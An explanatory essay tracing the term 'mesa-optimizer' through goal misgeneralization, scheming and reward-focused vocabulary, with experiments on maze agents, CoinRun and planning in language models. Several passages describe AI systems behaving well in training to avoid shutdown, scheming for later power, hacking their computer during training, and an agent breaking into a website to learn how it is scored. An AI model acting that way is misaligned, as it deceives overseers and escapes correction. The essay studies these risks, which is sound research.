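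The researchers' control over the mouse was also incomplete. They measured how likely the mouse was to take each step of the direct path to a chosen square. In small mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven that tracked the cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to it. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing multiple goals that depend on context. Learned heuristics, such as "approach nearby cheese" and "otherwise head up and right", would fit these results without any search.

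### Planned words in language models

Language models produce text one token at a time, but some prepare for words that come much later. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that included an experiment on rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had broken the model's internal activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

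These features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They made the phrase "like a" more likely, which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually changing the rest of the line to fit.

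The planned word works like a target that researchers can edit, as the position of the cheese does in the maze network. The experiment also suggests that the model had "habit" as an alternative, but it does not show that the model drafts several complete lines, scores them and chooses the best.

Hanna and Ameisen separate two parts of this behaviour. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. They tested both in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

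The largest model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article "an". Switching such features off made models less likely to write "an" where they had previously done so correctly. Making the features five times stronger helped models that had got the article wrong, including some of the smaller ones. The edits hardly affected sentences that needed "a", which the models tended to write anyway.

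Couplets were harder for the models. Given 985 first lines, the larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the largest seldom shaped the rest of the line around it. Not every model that can rhyme, then, seems to plan as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

Other work from 2026 also finds that whether a model plans depends on the model and on what counts as planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning for rhymes and answers even in the smallest models it considers, with stronger effects in larger ones. The researchers could change the planned rhyme by adding the average difference between a model's internal values for two kinds of text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the values redirects the model to a different rhyme. Only the redirection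 shows that the model uses the information.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some machine-learning researchers use "mesa-optimization" for a different process. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that transformers do this by running something like gradient descent on those examples. The paper takes the term from Hubinger and colleagues.

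For example, suppose a transformer reads the numbers 1, 2, 4 and has to predict the next one. It could assume that each number is φ times the previous one, and look for the value of φ that makes this error small:

L(φ) = ½ [(2 − φ × 1)² + (4 − φ × 2)²]

The slope of this error is 5φ − 10. Starting from φ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, three steps of gradient descent give φ = 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The prediction for the next number is 4φ, so it rises from 4 to 6 to 7, approaching the correct answer, 8. The estimate of φ exists only in the internal values that the transformer computes for this sequence.

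A simplified kind of attention can carry out such a step. Starting from φ = 0, the first prediction is

0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 4 = 4

The procedure multiplies each number by the one before it, adds the products, and multiplies the total by the learning rate and the latest number. Attention without its usual normalization can compute sums of this form, so training can produce the procedure without anyone programming it in.

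*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a transformer with a single simplified attention layer and proves that ordinary training produces gradient descent of this kind under certain conditions. In a case where a key condition fails, the trained network generally does not perform standard gradient descent. Even when it does, it recovers the true pattern behind the sequence only under a stronger condition. The analysis does not establish what happens in larger models.

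The process meets part of the 2019 definition, since it searches through possible values of φ by gradient descent. It is less clear that the objective is explicit, because the sum above follows from the squared error but nothing in it calculates that error. To make the transformer minimize a different kind of error, someone would have to change the attention computation itself.

More importantly, the objective is a prediction error, not a goal about the world. An agent that forecast a shop's weekly sales and wanted its forecasts to come true might try to influence the shop's customers, but this process can reduce its error only by adjusting φ. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that this kind of mesa-optimization does not amount to agentic behaviour. Evidence for it therefore lends little support to the worry that a trained network will pursue a goal of its own.

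### Does written reasoning count as search?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so some of the search and planning that researchers had to look for inside Leela or the Sokoban network may appear in plain text. A model asked for the cheapest way to get to a conference might write down three itineraries, work out the price of each and recommend the cheapest. If asked for the fastest way instead, it may consider the same three and choose a different one. This process appears to meet every part of the 2019 definition, including an objective that someone can change separately from the search.

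The definition requires an internal search but does not say whether "the system" includes the text a model writes and rereads. The model's itineraries are in its output, but a chess engine also stores the moves it is considering in memory and reads them back later. The search takes place inside the system if the system includes this text, and mostly outside if the system is a single pass through the network. Including the text makes more sense for predicting what a deployed model will do.

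More seriously, the written comparison may not determine the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had done so. It described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, but inside the model one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have affected the result. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the model reads that reasoning before continuing, but it may still leave out the real reason for the choice.

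Researchers can test whether the written reasoning determines the recommendation by changing the price of one itinerary in the text, or deleting the cheapest option, and letting the model continue. If the recommendation changes as a comparison of prices would predict, the model is using the written prices. If it recommends the same airline whatever the prices, something else determines the recommendation. This is activation patching applied to words, and it is much easier than finding the right values inside a network. It can still miss a comparison that happens inside the network, where Leela's look-ahead takes place.

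*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) treats this kind of search as a method in its own right. In most systems that use a language model to improve a prompt or program, a separate controller decides how to search and the model only suggests local changes. The paper asks whether a model with suitable tools can run the search by reasoning alone. Its task is to find the text *z* that earns the highest average reward:

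z* = argmax over z of E[r(x, Y)]

Here *x* is an example of the task, *Y* is the system's output when it uses *z*, and *r* is the reward for that output. The objective is explicit, and an engineer can replace *r* without retraining the model. A model that succeeds at this is an optimizer in nearly the 2019 sense, at least while it works on the task.

But the model's ability to search came from training, while the objective of finding cheap flights came from the engineer's prompt. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned about objectives that training leaves in a network without anyone choosing them. This model may stop looking for cheap flights once the conversation ends, and it may look for expensive ones tomorrow if asked. If it also has a lasting objective that determines which requests it carries out and how, a list of itineraries won't reveal that objective.

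Training could strengthen the search a model does in its written reasoning, whether or not the model has an objective of its own. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, with reinforcement learning then teaching the model to reproduce the successful ones. This rewards reasoning that reaches correct answers across many tasks, each with its own criterion, so the model gets practice at pursuing whatever objective it is given. The practice would look much the same if the model pursued those objectives only as a means to another one. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, but they consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

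## From mesa-optimizer to goal misgeneralization and later terms

Taufeeque and colleagues called their Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer only after tracing how its weights extend paths and choose between them. Nobody has studied most networks this closely, but they can still pursue the wrong thing. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several names for this failure that don't depend on finding a search inside the network. Each new name made cases easier to recognize but usually explained less about their cause.

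### What the older names assumed

Langosco and colleagues note that people have publicly discussed the problem since at least 2016, under names such as "subsystem reasoning", "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers". Hubinger and colleagues thought "daemon" sounded too human. It also suggested a general intelligence to some people, whereas a mesa-optimizer might be able to search only for chess moves. "Inner optimizer" misled readers into imagining several agents emerging inside a network.

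"Mesa-optimizer" avoided these suggestions but still implied an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, was dissatisfied with both halves of the word, even though the team had spent a long time choosing it.

### Barnett's two counterexamples

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that the definition of a mesa-optimizer excludes systems it ought to cover. People usually give humans as the main example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the process that selected them. But most human behaviour does not involve comparing options against an explicit objective, so humans do not seem to meet the definition.

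One commenter doubted this, arguing that the September 11 attackers must have searched for a plan. Barnett agreed that some deliberate planning qualifies, such as listing possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and choosing the cheapest. But he considered walking around, looking for food and talking to people more typical of human behaviour. He guessed that the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so what a person does depends mostly on the heuristics that suggest those alternatives. The two also disagreed about what "explicit" means. The commenter suggested that connections in the brain might encode a person's objective, whereas Barnett would call an objective explicit only if someone could easily extract it.

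Barnett's other counterexample is a small network in a maze of keys and chests. The network earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. If keys are scarce in training, heading for the nearest key works well. The network could do this without planning a route, by following a wall until it sees a key and then moving towards it. The only selection would be in its last layer, which outputs the highest-scoring move. In a maze with many keys and few chests, it would keep collecting keys it didn't need, just as a network that searched for routes to keys would.

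Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization" for failures like this. He credited it to Hjalmar Wijk, and a commenter traced it to an earlier post by Paul Christiano. It applies when a system trained on one objective does something else after deployment, with results so bad that people would have preferred the system to fail completely. The term does not imply that the system performs search or has goals.

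A commenter asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett had none ready but replied that if humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, a system does not need to be one to be dangerous. An example followed in January 2020. A program learns to land a spacecraft using a set of rules and a switch that picks the right rule for each situation. The landing pad is always red in training, so the rules fire the thrusters according to where the red ground is. Over different terrain, the program could steer skilfully towards red ground that is not a landing pad.

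### How much theory to keep

Mikulik agreed that "mesa-optimizer" assumed too much, but thought that "malign generalization" assumed too little. He separated two claims that the 2019 paper had combined. The first is that trained systems are well described as optimizers, which he was happy to drop. The second, which he called Mesa≠Base, is that these systems' own goals generally differ from the reward, however the systems are best described. He wanted to keep this claim because it explains why a competent system might cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. It requires only a distinction between a system's goal and the criterion used to select it, which even Dennett's intentional stance allows. Mikulik wished for a term for this claim that avoided the word "optimizer".

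Barnett was more cautious, arguing that people who do not understand a phenomenon well should describe what they observe, because a wrong model will lead them to wrong conclusions. For example, researchers who believe that a network is an optimizer may use interpretability tools to search for an explicit objective that the network does not have.

Rohin Shah, who took part in the same discussion, distinguished three levels of assumption:

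1. The system generalizes in some harmful way.
2. It does so in a way that makes sense to call goal-directed, and the goal is different from the base objective. "Goal" here has the sense it has in the intentional stance.
3. It contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

Barnett's key collector fits the second level but not the third. Shah was worried about the second level, and thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the third. He wanted researchers to test their proposed solutions against the second level and, if they got the level wrong, to err by assuming too little. Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted that he usually used "mesa-optimiser" for the second level himself, although this was strictly a misuse.

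Another commenter defended the idea of explicit optimization with a story about three prisoners. Alice spends every free moment working out how to escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour on escape, half of it watching the guards and half thinking. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail against Carol is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make all five fail at once. The commenter concluded that explicit optimization for the wrong objective matters if it explains any substantial part of a system's behaviour, even if it doesn't explain most of it.

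This is a good reply to the argument from human beings, because a person who plans for one hour a day can be as dangerous as one who plans all day. But it does not apply to the key collector, which never plans. Shah thought that the commenter and Barnett did not really disagree, because the argument for risk requires only a system whose capabilities generalize while its objective does not. But he added that the definition affects which solutions people try. A method for reading a mesa-objective from a network's weights might work on Alice but not on Bob.

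### Hubinger's diagram

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger tried to give both the narrow and the wide problem a place in one scheme.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent does nothing that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The best policy for the agent's behavioural objective would be impact aligned |
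| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioural objective even under distribution shift |
| Outer alignment | Any model that performed optimally on the base objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned |
| Objective robustness | The best policy for the agent's behavioural objective would be aligned with the base objective |
| Inner alignment | The best policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective would be aligned with the base objective |

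Hubinger connected these with arrows, so that solving the problems on the left solves the one on the right:

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

inner alignment → objective robustness, if the model is a mesa-optimizer

The key collector lacks objective robustness, but it has no mesa-objective, so the concept of inner alignment does not apply to it. Hubinger therefore used "objective robustness" for the wider problem and kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers. He classified deceptive alignment as a failure of inner alignment because he assumed that deception requires mesa-optimization. Without that assumption, deceptive alignment would be a failure of objective robustness.

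The last arrow depends on a mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective matching its mesa-objective. The two may differ if the mesa-optimizer has false beliefs. For example, the robot that cleans because it believes cleaning destroys dirt only appears to want a clean floor.

A reviewer of the post questioned the first arrow using the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher's objective is good but the impact is terrible, so according to the diagram the researcher must lack capability robustness. The reviewer could not see in what sense this was true, and thought the definitions needed to be made precise in at least a very simple mathematical model.

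*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) objects to using the word "intent" in a definition based on the behavioural objective, because that objective describes what a system brings about and so seems to concern impact. The post proposes defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead, so that inner and outer alignment together would guarantee it. But then only mesa-optimizers could have intentions. One commenter pointed out that this would mean humans could not act intentionally either, and asked for a notion that also covers messier goals, such as several heuristics that partly compete. The same commenter wrote that neither they nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice. This surprised another reader, who remembered an earlier comment in which Shah expected advanced AI built with deep learning to involve them.

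### Objectives or generalization

The remaining disagreement was about whether to start from objectives or from generalization. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* contrasts Hubinger's "objective-focused approach" with Shah's "generalization-focused approach". The researchers who ran the CoinRun experiment described below had introduced both labels in June 2021.

In the objective-focused approach, developers have to find a base objective that would be good to pursue in every situation, and then make sure that the model adopts it. The generalization-focused approach is about the model's behaviour rather than its objective. Developers have to get the behaviour they want in training, and then make sure that the model never behaves catastrophically on any other input.

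In the objective-focused approach, "outer alignment" concerns how a base objective would score behaviour in every possible situation, while in the generalization-focused approach it concerns only whether the base objective produces good behaviour in training. One argument for the second definition is that a reward has no influence on a network in situations where nobody computes it. For example, if every coin in training is at the end of a level, the network is unaffected by how the reward function would have scored a coin in the middle.

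The generalization-focused approach also covers more systems, including those that run on a mixture of complicated heuristics and have no internal objective that anyone could usefully describe. The objective-focused approach is more useful if a network represents a goal, because researchers can then ask how the concepts in that goal will apply to new situations.

The CoinRun team used Hubinger's term "objective robustness" for their finding. They avoided "inner misalignment" because many readers associated it with mesa-optimization, and they did not want anyone to think they had demonstrated mesa-optimization for the first time.

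### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

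They then trained more agents on levels where the coin was sometimes elsewhere. Moving it in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it in the test, and moving it more often helped further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would have, so "move right" does not completely describe their behaviour.

To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it each time. The network also had a second output, called the critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The engineers had rewarded the agent for reaching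 the coin, but the network's goal could be described as reaching the wall or moving right, depending on whether one looks at the critic or the policy.

The team also built Barnett's maze of keys and chests. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Before the experiment, Mikulik had said he did not know whether such behaviour would be enough to establish mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple. The agent was a feedforward network, like the one Barnett had imagined, but the team did not examine how it chose its moves in this experiment.

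In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line, and the researchers then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's inductive bias.

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization formally using the comparison between agents and devices described earlier. A policy's goal misgeneralizes if the policy earns little reward in the test environment and the agent hypothesis explains its behaviour better than the device hypothesis. They checked this in a small grid. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

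| Behaviour in the test grid | Agent (−ln probability) | Device (−ln probability) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Always reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The definition separates the cases well here, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and it is usually hard to say in advance how likely each possible objective is.

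### Goal misgeneralization

Shah proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it in the 2022 version of their paper in place of "objective robustness failure". They wanted a single term for the phenomenon that people wouldn't confuse with giving a system the wrong reward.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it for any learning system, not only for reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the behaviour as performing a task well in that setting. The model is capable of a task if a small amount of tuning, such as a better prompt or a little further training, would quickly make it perform the task well. A model's goal has misgeneralized when all of the following hold in the test setting:

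1. The model is capable of what its designers intended.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The model does not need to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. The first condition, that the model could have done the intended task in the new setting, is not part of Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

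One of the experiments, Monster Gridworld, shows how this can happen without anyone changing the environment. An agent earns +1 for each apple it collects and −1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

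One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always present, and was then tested on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters and still kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had encountered situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

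The short training contained evidence about which goal was right, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have scored well in the first 25 steps. The trained agent's behaviour in the test fell between the intended goal of preferring shields only when monsters are present and the goal of always preferring them.

In another example, which the researchers found rather than designed, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe its negative rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure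 counts as goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent no longer did anything competently.

The term also covers much simpler behaviour. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had two unknown values to ask for. When the model then had to evaluate 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. This could equally be called a habit, and it would probably be a borderline case under Orseau and colleagues' test, because "ask, then answer" is as short when stated as a rule as when stated as a goal.

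The two papers differ on how goal misgeneralization relates to mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues treat them as distinct, because a model could run an internal search for exactly the objective its designers intended. This view fits the 2019 definition better, since a mesa-optimizer can be robustly aligned. Such a model could still be dangerous if it pursued the right objective in ways its designers didn't want. For example, a forecasting system might make its own predictions come true.

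### Failures of goals and failures of ability

The distinction between losing an ability and pursuing the wrong goal is hard to define precisely using behaviour alone. A system's behavioural objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. If that method treats everything the system does as optimal, the system always does well by its own objective, so it can never fail for lack of ability. If we instead measure ability by the base objective, any system that gets stuck also has a behavioural objective that differs from it, so every failure of ability is also a failure of goals.

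A better method would need some way to tell mistakes from preferences. The CoinRun agent could have lacked the ability to pursue coins in unfamiliar places. Langosco and colleagues find it more natural to say that it had learned to navigate levels and was navigating to the wrong place. This reading is sensible because the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it is a judgement about which description is more useful.

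Shah and colleagues use a definition of capability, which they call provisional, that can be checked in practice. If a little extra training with moved coins is enough to make the agent collect them, the agent probably already had most of the necessary abilities. People would still have to agree on how much training counts as a little.

A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* described how the problem affects experiments. If an agent's behaviour so far fits several objectives, and it does badly when researchers test it on one of them in a new environment, it may have lost an ability, or it may never have been pursuing that objective. The commenter proposed that an agent's true objective is one that fits its actions in every possible environment. This idea has a mathematical result behind it. If an agent always acts optimally and there are finitely many situations and actions, an experimenter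 who could vary the environment without limit could recover the agent's reward function, apart from differences such as its scale.

No real experimenter can do this, as the commenter acknowledged, and trained networks do not always act optimally. Another participant doubted that one can separate an agent from its environment clearly enough to move the same agent into every other environment. Even so, the result explains why testing a network in more varied situations leaves fewer goals that fit its behaviour.

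### What the wider term does not explain

Shah and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal a network will learn. They also warn that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure and so provide little information about how often it occurs.

The limitation matters most for deception. Shah and colleagues imagine one highly capable system that does what its designers intended, and another that pursues a different goal but behaves well because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. The two systems behave identically in training, so Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. Some of the proposed remedies therefore depend on a model's internals, which the definition does not mention.

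Mikulik had made a related point in defence of the older term. If researchers know that a system makes decisions by internally evaluating some quantity, they can predict that the description will fail wherever that evaluation is not properly connected to the rest of the system. They cannot predict this if they know only that the system looks as if it is maximizing the quantity. The chess network that evaluated the winning move correctly but played another is an example of such a failure.

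Goal misgeneralization also excludes some cases that "mesa-optimizer" covers, because it requires a difference between training and testing. Suppose a model searches for plans that serve the wrong objective and, during training, hacks the computer it is running on. The model would clearly be a misaligned mesa-optimizer, but its behavior would not be goal misgeneralization unless the moment of the attack counts as a new situation.

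| System | Misaligned mesa-optimizer? | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans routes to keys it does not need | Yes | Yes |
| Collects the same keys by a learned heuristic | No | Yes |
| Searches for chests, as intended | No | No |
| Searches for the wrong thing and hacks its computer during training | Yes | No |

Real cases can also be hard to classify because it may be unclear which behaviour was rewarded in training. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained using human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then pursued the same goal when asked a harmful one. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the reward would have been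 wrong and the model would have learned what it was trained to do. One would need to know how the raters scored similar answers to decide between these explanations, and this can't be determined from the model's behaviour.

### Later terms

"Mesa-optimizer" remained in use after these alternatives appeared. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the term to a general audience, using the 2019 paper as its main source. In technical work, the term's meaning varies. Researchers used it in 2023 for transformers that fit a pattern to their prompt, and in 2025 for the Sokoban network. On an undated page about its research, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, says that mesa-optimization occurs when a trained network contains the machinery to optimize or to exhibit agency. Including agency makes this broader than the 2019 definition,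 since a system might exhibit agency without searching. Only a count over time could show whether the term has become less common.

The meaning of "inner alignment" has widened. In 2020 Hubinger tried to reserve the term for mesa-optimizers, but Shah and colleagues use "inner misalignment" for any difference between the objective designers build into training and the one that best describes what the system does. Some researchers preferred the narrow sense because they thought that only a powerful optimizer with the wrong goal could cause a catastrophe, and that other generalization errors would be much less serious.

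Some newer terms imply more about a system than "goal misgeneralization" does. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "scheming" for AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the current training episode, and perform well as a means to that end. The CoinRun agent meets none of these conditions. Unlike "mesa-optimizer", which concerns how a system computes, "scheming" concerns what the system wants and knows. It does not require an explicit objective function or any particular search algorithm, but it does attribute a specific goal and plan to the system.

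In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris classify possible motivations by asking which would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. A system might seek reward itself, scheme, or have a mixture of drives that together score well. All three could produce the same high score, which is the ambiguity that Shah and colleagues described. Mallen and Shlegeris also explain why each motivation might survive training, which the term "goal misgeneralization" does not.

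Reports on real incidents also attribute motives. METR described what seemed to be the agents' main motive in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face after investigating it. Investigators can support such a claim with an agent's actions and written reasoning, without establishing whether the network searches. But a motive inferred from one incident may not be a lasting goal. An agent that breaks into a website to find out how an evaluation is scored might want high scores in general, or it might have wanted a high score only because of the task it was given. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the task and see whether the agent still tries to learn how it is scored.

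## Do names such as goal, reward and optimizer mislead researchers?

"Goal misgeneralization" implies less about a network's internals than "mesa-optimizer" does, but it still describes the network with a word that people use about themselves. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to this practice fifty years ago, when AI programs were far simpler.

### McDermott's test

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Naming code by its purpose is good practice in ordinary programming, where a programmer who calls a routine "SORT" knows what sorting is and can check that the routine does it. But nobody had yet written a program that understands, so a researcher who called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" had assumed what the program was supposed to show.

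McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The researcher could also choose a name that describes the mechanism. Someone who theorizes that understanding consists of finding intersections in networks of nodes could call the loop "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER", which would let others see the theory and dispute it.

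*Truly Part of You* quotes another of McDermott's examples. Some programs stored facts as labelled links, such as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), which looks like knowledge about happiness. If a programmer renames one label, the link becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much more dubious. The program runs exactly as before, because only the reader used the label's English meaning.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later revived McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name a common fallacy about AI, as the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes.

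### Turner's list of suspect terms

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Alex Turner applied McDermott's argument to the vocabulary of AI safety. The list of suspect terms is long and includes these:

| Term | What it refers to | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number that training uses to adjust the weights | Something the network finds attractive |
| Agent | Often just a network trained by reinforcement learning | Something with a will of its own |
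| Utility | A number that represents how a system ranks options | A quantity inside the system that it tries to increase |
| Mesa-objective | The criterion in a network's internal search, if it has one | That the network has one, and that it governs all its behaviour |

Turner's most detailed example is "discount rate", the factor by which training reduces the weight of later rewards. People who apply the term to the trained network may assume that the network grades its own plans, grades them in only one way, and adds up scores over time with the same discount. None of these assumptions follows from the training procedure.

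Turner accepts that some of these terms are useful and that people need them to communicate, but urges readers to replace them with more literal phrases, at least in their own thinking. For example, Turner suggests replacing "optimal" with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations".

"Optimizer" in the 2019 sense passes McDermott's test fairly well. Like "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER", its definition describes a mechanism that researchers can look for. But it doesn't follow that a network that searches has a coherent objective. Looser uses of the word do worse on the test. One commenter on Turner's essay wished people would avoid "optimize" because it lets them skip asking which feedback loop changes the quantity, when the loop runs, whether it has the same effect each time, and what else it affects.

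### What reward does in one training step

Turner had already made a detailed case about one of these words in 2022, arguing that reward is not, in general, what a trained network optimizes for. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE is among the simplest. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives its aim for a language model as:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[R(x, y)]

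Here *x* is a question, *y* is the model's response and *R* is the reward. In that paper's task, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the correct one. The formula describes the weights that training is meant to find, but the model doesn't have to compute anything like it. A single update is:

new weights = old weights + η × R × gradient of log π_θ(y | x)

The gradient gives the direction that makes the response more probable, and the reward multiplies the size of the step.

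Suppose a coding model has one weight *w* and submits a proposed edit with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 50% at *w* = 0. If it submits the edit, the slope of log *p* is 1 − *p* = 0.5, so an update with a learning rate of 0.4 changes *w* by 0.2 × *R*, where *R* is the reward.

| Reward | New weight | New probability of submitting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
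| 5 | 1 | 73% |

The reward comes after the model has acted and affects the model only by scaling the update to its weights. The model may never receive the reward as an input, and the update alone does not make the model value reward. Turner suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater".

What the update strengthens depends on what the model already represents. Suppose the model has two internal signals. Signal *a* is 1 if an edit would fix the bug and 0 otherwise. Signal *b* is 1 if the edit would satisfy the grader, the program that assigns the reward, and 0 otherwise. The model submits an edit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁a + w₂b))), where the weights w₁ and w₂ both start at 0. It submits an edit that fixes the bug and satisfies the grader, and gets a reward of 1.

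If the model has no representation of the grader, *b* is always 0. The update raises w₁ to 0.2 and leaves w₂ at 0, so the probability of submitting an edit that would satisfy the grader without fixing the bug stays at 50%. But if the model represents both facts, the same reward for the same edit raises both weights to 0.2, and that probability rises to 55%.

In 2022, Turner expected most networks to resemble the model without a representation of the grader. If engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, its internal activity at that moment will mostly concern rubbish and bins, so training will strengthen that activity. Turner also rejected the argument that selecting networks for high reward must produce networks that aim for reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success, but people care about many other things. Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find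 the policy with the highest reward, but Turner pointed out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

The word "reward" has a similar double meaning outside AI. In 2026 slides on how reward applies to natural agents, de Font Reaulx identifies two opposing demands on it: it should provide simple signals for updating behaviour, and it should be something the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

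### Can a network still learn to aim at reward?

Turner accepted that systems built to plan for reward do aim at it, but regarded them as exceptions. The writer Gwern disagreed, according to a question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Policy-gradient training may also produce a network that has learned to pursue reward, since nothing in the update rule prevents it. The slot-machine agents that Demski discussed are a simple example.

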